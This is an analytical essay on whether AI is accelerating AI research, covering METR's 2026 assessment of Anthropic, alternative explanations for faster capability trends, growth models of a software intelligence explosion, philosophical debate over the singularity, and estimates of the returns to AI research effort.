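METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed the acceleration directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

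The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and Anthropic's version adds many internal tests. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

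Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR puts the acceleration at around 2 on "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks with clear goals, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The internal tests are also becoming too easy for the models, which makes further gains harder to detect.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If that means four-fifths of the extra 0.9, AI alone would account for an acceleration of about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

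Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

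The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public numbers, and that the index is only the part of the argument METR was allowed to show (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

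Anthropic's public estimate was lower. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, and that it was less confident of this than before (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because a doubling is one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR thinks the July models may already have crossed that threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

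The result did surprise some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### The uplift that a doubling would require

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a simple extrapolation from it leads to superintelligence within a year.

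If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in overall progress has to come from algorithms. By the earlier estimate, algorithms supply 56 percent of progress. Doubling the total would therefore mean raising their contribution from 0.56 to 1.56 times the old total rate, which makes algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the uplift, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast needs an uplift of 4 to 9. The table applies this simple model to several values, using the 56 percent share.

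| Uplift to researchers | Acceleration of algorithmic progress | Acceleration of AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

METR's figure of 1.9 corresponds to an uplift of about 7. Cotra argues that the current uplift must be higher, perhaps around 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

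The match between the 12 and Cotra's 10 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 12 is a self-report, and METR's trial gave people reason to distrust self-reports of this kind. Cotra's 10 depends on the assumption that AI caused the acceleration.

The timing is also a problem, because METR's figure of 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025. In March 2026, almost halfway through, the median researcher at Anthropic claimed an uplift of 4, which the company thought was too high. In the table, an uplift of 4 gives an acceleration of only 1.6, and the uplift in late 2025 would have been smaller still. So unless the model is badly wrong, AI can hardly explain the full speed-up from the start of the period. Other factors, which METR believes mattered in late 2025, would explain some of the gap, and critics have suggested what they might be.

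### Other explanations for the faster trend

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the gap may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist (2024) proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun that year. Responding to METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had a very similar break in their trend in 2024, when OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled, at a time when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic had no such break until late 2025, when its rate of progress also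 increased by about a factor of two. Perhaps Anthropic was just late in getting the full benefit of the same training method.

This is a serious rival to METR's explanation. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated and that reasoning models seemed to be the reason, so the pace of progress can jump without AI doing the research. A new training method should raise the rate of progress once and then leave it steady, while a strengthening feedback loop should make the rate keep rising. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's scores after the break look roughly like a straight line, but they cover only a few models from one year, and a gentle upward curve would be hard to tell from a line.

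Mythos also makes the trend harder to interpret, because it belonged to a larger class of model than its predecessors. A single jump at Mythos explains the public models' scores fairly well, but Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump alone fits badly, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits well. If so, the acceleration is real but somewhat smaller than METR's headline figure.

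In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training teaches it to carry out tasks, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to early 2026.

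The apparent sevenfold acceleration may have an ordinary explanation that has little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the sudden drop would come from OpenAI fixing its pretraining problem, applying the improvements that people had accumulated in the meantime, and then using compute it already had for larger runs.

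Capability indices show no matching break for OpenAI. METR's researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The same company can therefore seem to be accelerating sharply by one measure and hardly at all by another. METR's estimate for Anthropic depends on a capability index, which is at least closer than loss to what models can do for their users.

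### Discoveries and research judgement

If AI is speeding up research, new results should arrive faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a speedup in public records up to August 2026 and found very different patterns across fields.

Disclosures of security flaws rose most sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though METR found the speedup hard to measure. METR's figures are already out of date, since it made its count before an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

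Progress in algorithms, which matters most for the software feedback loop, had not clearly accelerated. METR examined seven long-running records, including contests to train small AI models quickly, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial optimisation tool. AI had contributed to two of them. An AI system cut the record for training an image classifier by about 23 percent, and AI produced five improvements in a contest to train a small language model. The rate of improvement did not clearly change in any of the seven. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", given how well AI had done on individual optimisation problems.

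Secrecy could explain this, since a laboratory that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret. OpenAI has said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made generating text over 15 percent more efficient. People may also have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve a chess program. The public record therefore doesn't rule out a large acceleration inside Anthropic. But it is evidence against the idea that good coding agents automatically speed up algorithmic progress wherever people use them, because anyone could enter the contests with publicly available models.

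Another possibility is that AI is still weak at choosing what to try. A 2026 "shadow evaluation" tested something close to this by having AI attempt research questions from people's unpublished work. The researchers who had done that work judged the AI's attempts and rejected them. Few people could have been better qualified to judge, and the models could not have learned the answers in training because the work was unpublished. But researchers may favour their own approach, and the test covers only AI working alone. An AI that fails to produce an acceptable study by itself might still save the same researchers months as an assistant.

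In April 2026, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always tell whether an idea had worked. Unpublished research questions usually have no such score. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

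METR found the same limit inside Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from brilliant ideas, and that Claude is already good at this work. If this is right, AI could double the pace of progress while people still choose nearly all the research questions.

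## When feedback outweighs diminishing returns

Even if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, the pace may not double again. Each improvement gives a company more AI labour for research, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Premise 2 is true if AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

Forethought illustrates this race with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

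Suppose the next doubling takes three times as many papers, six in all. Two researchers need three months to write them. If the requirement triples again to 18 papers, the four researchers now available need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last.

Suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit within eight months, so the model gives infinite efficiency at that point.

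Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

### Jones's growth equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 as a model of technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

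The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers sometimes have the same idea, and they spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. If it is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.62 times as fast (2<sup>0.7</sup>).

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

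growth rate of A = δ L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a fixed number of human researchers can achieve to 2<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 71 percent, of its previous value. Steady exponential growth therefore requires more and more researchers. This fits the twentieth century, when economic growth stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

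### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour is the compute *C* that runs it, multiplied by its efficiency, so L = C × A. Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same step in 1985, in a model of AI speeding up the development of computer hardware. Substituting it into the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup> = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ−β</sup>

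If compute stays fixed, only *A* changes on the right-hand side. When λ is larger than β, the exponent λ − β is positive, so the growth rate rises with *A* and progress accelerates. When λ is smaller than β, progress slows. When the two are equal, growth is exactly exponential.

Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The growth rate stays steady when *L*<sup>λ</sup> and *A*<sup>β</sup> rise by the same factor. If labour doubles, *L*<sup>λ</sup> rises by a factor of 2<sup>λ</sup>, so *A* can rise by a factor of 2<sup>λ/β</sup>, which is *r* doublings, before growth falls back to its old rate.

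Suppose *r* is 2. Labour then needs to double only once for every two doublings of efficiency to keep up the pace. AI labour doubles every time efficiency doubles, so it grows faster than needed and the pace increases. If *r* is 0.5, labour would have to double twice for each doubling of efficiency, but it doubles only once, so the pace slows.

Forethought counts doublings of cumulative research effort because new technology builds on all the earlier work. Counting doublings of current effort would give the same ratio when effort grows at a steady exponential rate, since the two then double together. Using cumulative effort also lets people estimate *r* from human research before AI takes over the work.

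From here on, *r* means the ratio λ/β. Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent on *A* in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when either quantity is above 1, but their values can be very different. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, λ/β is 3, while Ord's exponent is 1.4.

### How quickly the doublings shrink

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so the next doubling takes 1/2<sup>λ−β</sup> times as long. Each doubling therefore takes 0.71 times as long as the one before if λ − β is 0.5, and 1.41 times as long if it is −0.5. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in both of these cases and in the exponential case between them.

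| Doubling | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Total for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

In the model's accelerating case, the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The first doubling takes 12 months, and all the later ones together take the remaining 29.

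An explosion above the threshold can still be slow. If λ − β is only 0.05, the first five doublings take 56 months, compared with 60 under exponential growth, and the infinite series of doublings takes 29 years. The timetable also depends on more than *r*. Its value is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, but each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last in the first case and 0.84 times as long in the second.

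Progress below the threshold can also be fast for a while if it starts fast. Forethought gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and automated research makes AI software twice as good in its first month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as good within a year.

### What the equation assumes

The model describes AI needing less compute to run, so that the same chips can run more copies. Ord calls this a model of an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He treats the efficiency version as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter whenever that helped more. Forethought tries to include such gains by counting any improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as a doubling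 of efficiency would. That definition makes sense, but improvements are very hard to measure this way.

Forethought also assumes that each doubling of effort always produces the same number of doublings in technology. Its main evidence comes from other fields, such as shipbuilding, aerospace and solar panels, where costs have tended to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubled. But that pattern is usually attributed to workers and companies learning from practice, and only partly to research. Forethought admits that most of its evidence is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn its analysis.

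The exponent λ may not stay constant either. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether from one thousand to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can split the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably a delayed one. The constant-λ assumption seems a serious problem for any estimate of *r* based on human researchers, because an automated workforce could be far larger.

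### Adding up several loops

Real AI progress involves more than one feedback loop, and AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of all the steps around it. Algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

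In the basic model, algorithmic efficiency affects the discovery of new algorithms in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which lets it contribute more to research. Suppose the direct effect has an elasticity of 0.3, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capabilities speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent. The effect through capabilities is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and progress slows down. If AI became somewhat more useful to researchers, so that each 1 percent gain in capabilities sped up discovery by 0.4 percent, the total would be 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

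A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so one very weak step makes the whole loop weak. If AI became much more capable in general but no better at finding algorithms, the elasticity of the step from general capability to finding algorithms would be zero, and so would the strength of the loop.

Jones's equation with AI researchers is a special case. *A* affects discovery directly with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also affects discovery through labour, because a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 1 percent to AI labour, which speeds up discovery by λ percent. The two elasticities add up to 1 − β + λ, which is Ord's exponent and is above 1 when λ is larger than β.

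Cunningham and colleagues extend the rule to economic loops, in which better AI brings in money for further development. The condition becomes more complicated because compute and data also accumulate, but in simple cases an economic loop adds to *r*. Suppose *r* is 0.8, so better software alone could not sustain acceleration. Suppose also that a 1 percent gain in capabilities lets a company buy 0.3 percent more training compute, and that 1 percent more training compute raises capabilities by 1 percent. The economic loop then adds 0.3, bringing the total to 1.1.

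Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, similarly add the *r* values for software, chip design and chip production. They warn that these values are related. If extra intelligence helps little with research, for example, all the loops will be weak. Both very fast acceleration and no acceleration are therefore more likely than if the loops were independent.

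Even a little feedback from other sectors can matter a lot. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation that combines full automation of software research with only 5 percent automation in other sectors. In the model, growth becomes infinite within six years. This result depends on values chosen to match past trends in AI, so it is better evidence that weak feedback loops can add up than it is of when an explosion would happen.

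The loop can also accelerate algorithmic efficiency without accelerating economic growth, because it needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities. AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge.

All these elasticities can change as AI improves. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. As the improved process uses less compute, the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to it falls towards zero, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

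### Why full automation does not settle the matter

Jones's equation shows why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Full automation makes the research workforce grow as AI improves, but it doesn't change how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even with fully automated research.

Good's machine might also never be used for research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability", when AI can do research as well and as cheaply as people, from automation, when AI actually does it. Companies may be slow to hand over the work, or regulators may not let them.

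Progress can accelerate without full automation. Suppose people still do some of the research, and 1 percent more AI labour adds only 0.7 percent to total research labour. If λ is 0.8, the loop through AI labour has a strength of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Progress accelerates if this strength exceeds β, as it would if β were 0.4. If β were 0.7, progress would slow down, but replacing the remaining people would raise the loop's strength to 0.8 and start an acceleration. So β determines whether acceleration requires the last stage of automation. The example assumes that more AI labour can partly make up for a fixed amount of human labour, which would be false if people were a strict bottleneck.

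In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research and development would speed up a transformation of economic growth but might not cause one by itself. They find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically under a much wider range of assumptions.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Philosophers have argued about the same threshold in terms of intelligence. Chalmers (2010) formalized Good's argument in *The Singularity*, reasoning that if people build AI more intelligent than themselves, it will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. His crucial assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design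 intelligent systems.

If the thesis is true and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers saw that the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 percent above its starting point.

He defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, but that it was enough to let him design a computer when an average person would design nothing of importance. He thought AI could leap to very different designs as well as improve existing ones step by step.

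Chalmers was aware that "intelligence" is hard to measure, and that an argument that works on one scale may fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. So he offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The second requirement addresses the worry that a narrow capability like programming could improve explosively without other abilities improving too.

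In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. He also recounted a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher", better than every existing teacher, could train even better teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. A likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and human brains have limits. The parody shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough to prove its conclusion, and that its defenders must also show that AI design differs from teaching in how much each generation gains.

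### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has shown this. The Turing example concerns a single moment at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is weak evidence that large gains would continue through many generations. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

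Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the researchers. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

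Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, but the growth models already include this. His evidence shows that β is above zero, while the acceleration stops only if β is larger than λ. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. After ten doublings of efficiency, a given amount of labour produces 1/32 of its original growth rate. But the AI workforce has also doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its original size, so overall growth is 32 times as fast.

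Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows the difference. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 even though research productivity fell 18-fold. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the effort needed to keep up that pace doubled only about four times. That is roughly five doublings of transistors per doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1, but there was no explosion, because people did the research.

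He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

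This is a good reason to doubt claims that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent as a person, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress will accelerate. In the elasticity rule, measuring capabilities on a different scale changes two steps of the loop in opposite ways. If better algorithms raise capabilities only half as fast on the new scale, each 1 percent gain in capabilities speeds up research by twice as much, so the product of the two effects stays the same. Acceleration depends on how much a better algorithm speeds up the search for the next one, which chess ratings don't measure.

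Chalmers also argued that even if AI could not become much more intelligent than humans, greater speed and numbers might have nearly the same effect. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years.

Thorstad's strongest point is that the acceleration would have to last. He counts diminishing returns as only one of five reasons to doubt an explosion, and he doesn't claim that they rule one out. His main complaint is that people who predict very fast growth through many orders of magnitude need correspondingly strong evidence that it will continue. Evidence from AI companies in 2026 is much better than a story about Turing, but it covers only a small part of the predicted growth.

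The history of the human population supports both sides. There were about 200 million people in year 0, and according to Davidson and colleagues, the next five doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They explain the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more people came up with more ideas for producing food, which then supported more people. Thorstad points out that a famous 1960 model extended this pattern and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The feedback outweighed diminishing returns for most of two thousand years, as the population grew thirtyfold, and then weakened within a few decades for reasons that had little to do with a shortage of ideas.

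## Estimates of the returns to AI research

If AI did all the research on fixed hardware, progress would keep accelerating only if *r*, the returns to research effort, were above 1. Most estimates of *r* from past AI research are somewhat above 1. But they come from a period when compute was growing severalfold a year, and one simple correction for this growth brings them below 1.

### How researchers estimate r

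Estimating *r* requires data over time on research input, such as the number of researchers, and on efficiency, measured for example by the compute it takes to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. Dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times input doubled gives *r*. If a field's workforce quadruples (two doublings) while the compute needed falls to an eighth (three doublings of efficiency), *r* is 1.5.

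This ratio is exact only when efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. If growth was speeding up, the ratio understates *r*, because progress had not yet caught up with the larger workforce. People did nearly all the research in the historical data, so applying the result to automated research requires assuming that AI labour will face the same returns.

The best-known work on diminishing returns covers ordinary industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research effort had risen while research productivity had fallen across many industries, products and firms. Cunningham and colleagues express the finding as an elasticity. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, 1 percent more technology raises the rate of discovery by well under 1 percent if the number of human researchers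 stays the same. Progress would accelerate by itself only if the figure were above 1 percent.

That elasticity is 1 − β in Jones's equation, whereas *r* also accounts for how much a larger workforce helps. An industry can have diminishing returns and a high *r*, as computer hardware does. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. Both figures may be somewhat too high, and they include spending on equipment, so *r* would be lower if only the amount of labour grew.

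### Estimates for AI software

For AI, Forethought relied mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for five areas of software and added its own rough calculation for algorithms in general.

| Area | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
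| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for computer vision, which Forethought considers the most relevant of Epoch's five, has a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure of 4 is much rougher. It is the ratio of a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year to growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Forethought then adjusted the numbers by judgement. Better fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency doesn't capture might raise it by up to another factor of two. These adjustments gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. For a world with fixed hardware, Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, partly because researchers could no longer look for the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of computing. This final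 range is centred near the threshold, but its position depends on all three adjustments, none of which has been measured.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) did a more formal analysis for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research input by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models.

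The estimates are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 3.2 for one field, but 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 for the other two. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency in each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

The separate values of λ and β are even less reliable than their ratio, *r*. The central estimate of λ, averaged over the three fields, is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope the data still give a reasonable estimate of *r*, but the speed of any explosion depends on λ and β separately.

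Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 instead of paper counts. In that period, the company's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guess that compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, based on how AI companies divide their spending. On that assumption, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, so *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

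The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later estimated, and the growth in research input were unchanged, *r* would be about 1.6.

None of these values accounts for the fact that in a software explosion, AI labour grows while the compute for experiments stays roughly fixed. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, doubling labour alone raises the total by only 26 percent (2<sup>1/3</sup>), and Ho and Whitfill conclude that every estimate of *r* should be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. This is a much larger cut than Forethought's, and on these numbers progress from automated research would keep slowing unless AI found ways to learn more from each experiment.

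### What could bias the estimates

Deciding whose work to count is hard. Language models commonly use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some layers of a neural network, which draw heavily on research in computer vision. Counting only papers on language would miss that research, but counting all computer vision papers would include many that did nothing for language models.

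Leaving people out biases *r* only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those of the people counted. Ho and Whitfill think this is probably true of academics, because universities have added staff and compute more slowly than AI companies. Suppose efficiency and company research both grow threefold a year, so that *r* appears to be 1. If total research input, including academics', grows only twofold a year, *r* is really 1.6.

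Growth in computing power biases the estimates in the other direction. Researchers had more compute for experiments almost every year, and counting only papers attributes the resulting discoveries to the researchers. With fixed compute, the same people would have discovered less.

Some improvements also work well only in large training runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If research input grew threefold a year, these rates would give an *r* of 0.83 and 0.37, respectively. Both values exclude progress in later stages of training, so they are too low as estimates for AI software as a whole, but the gap between them still matters.

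Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once algorithmic quality exceeds the available training compute. If compute is 100 units and algorithmic quality also reaches 100, capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Even if an automated workforce then raised algorithmic quality to a million, capability would stay at 10,000 until the developer bought more compute.

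They also argue that the real limit may be less strict. Developers expected their training runs to grow, so they looked for methods that suited large runs. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for different methods, as some academic laboratories already do. The historical pattern may therefore reflect what people looked for, and should not be treated as a fixed property of algorithms.

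Chan and colleagues note that the existing estimates track the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of this drop came from cheaper hardware, but software efficiency may well have improved faster for running models than for training them, which would make *r* higher than estimated. *r* would also be higher if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, because making AI smarter would then help more than running extra copies.

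### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from the historical data and experiments would be more useful. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improves its algorithms. If groups with little compute did nearly as well as the others, dividing *r* by three would lower it too much. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also want controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data, since an explosion could be less likely if much of it does.

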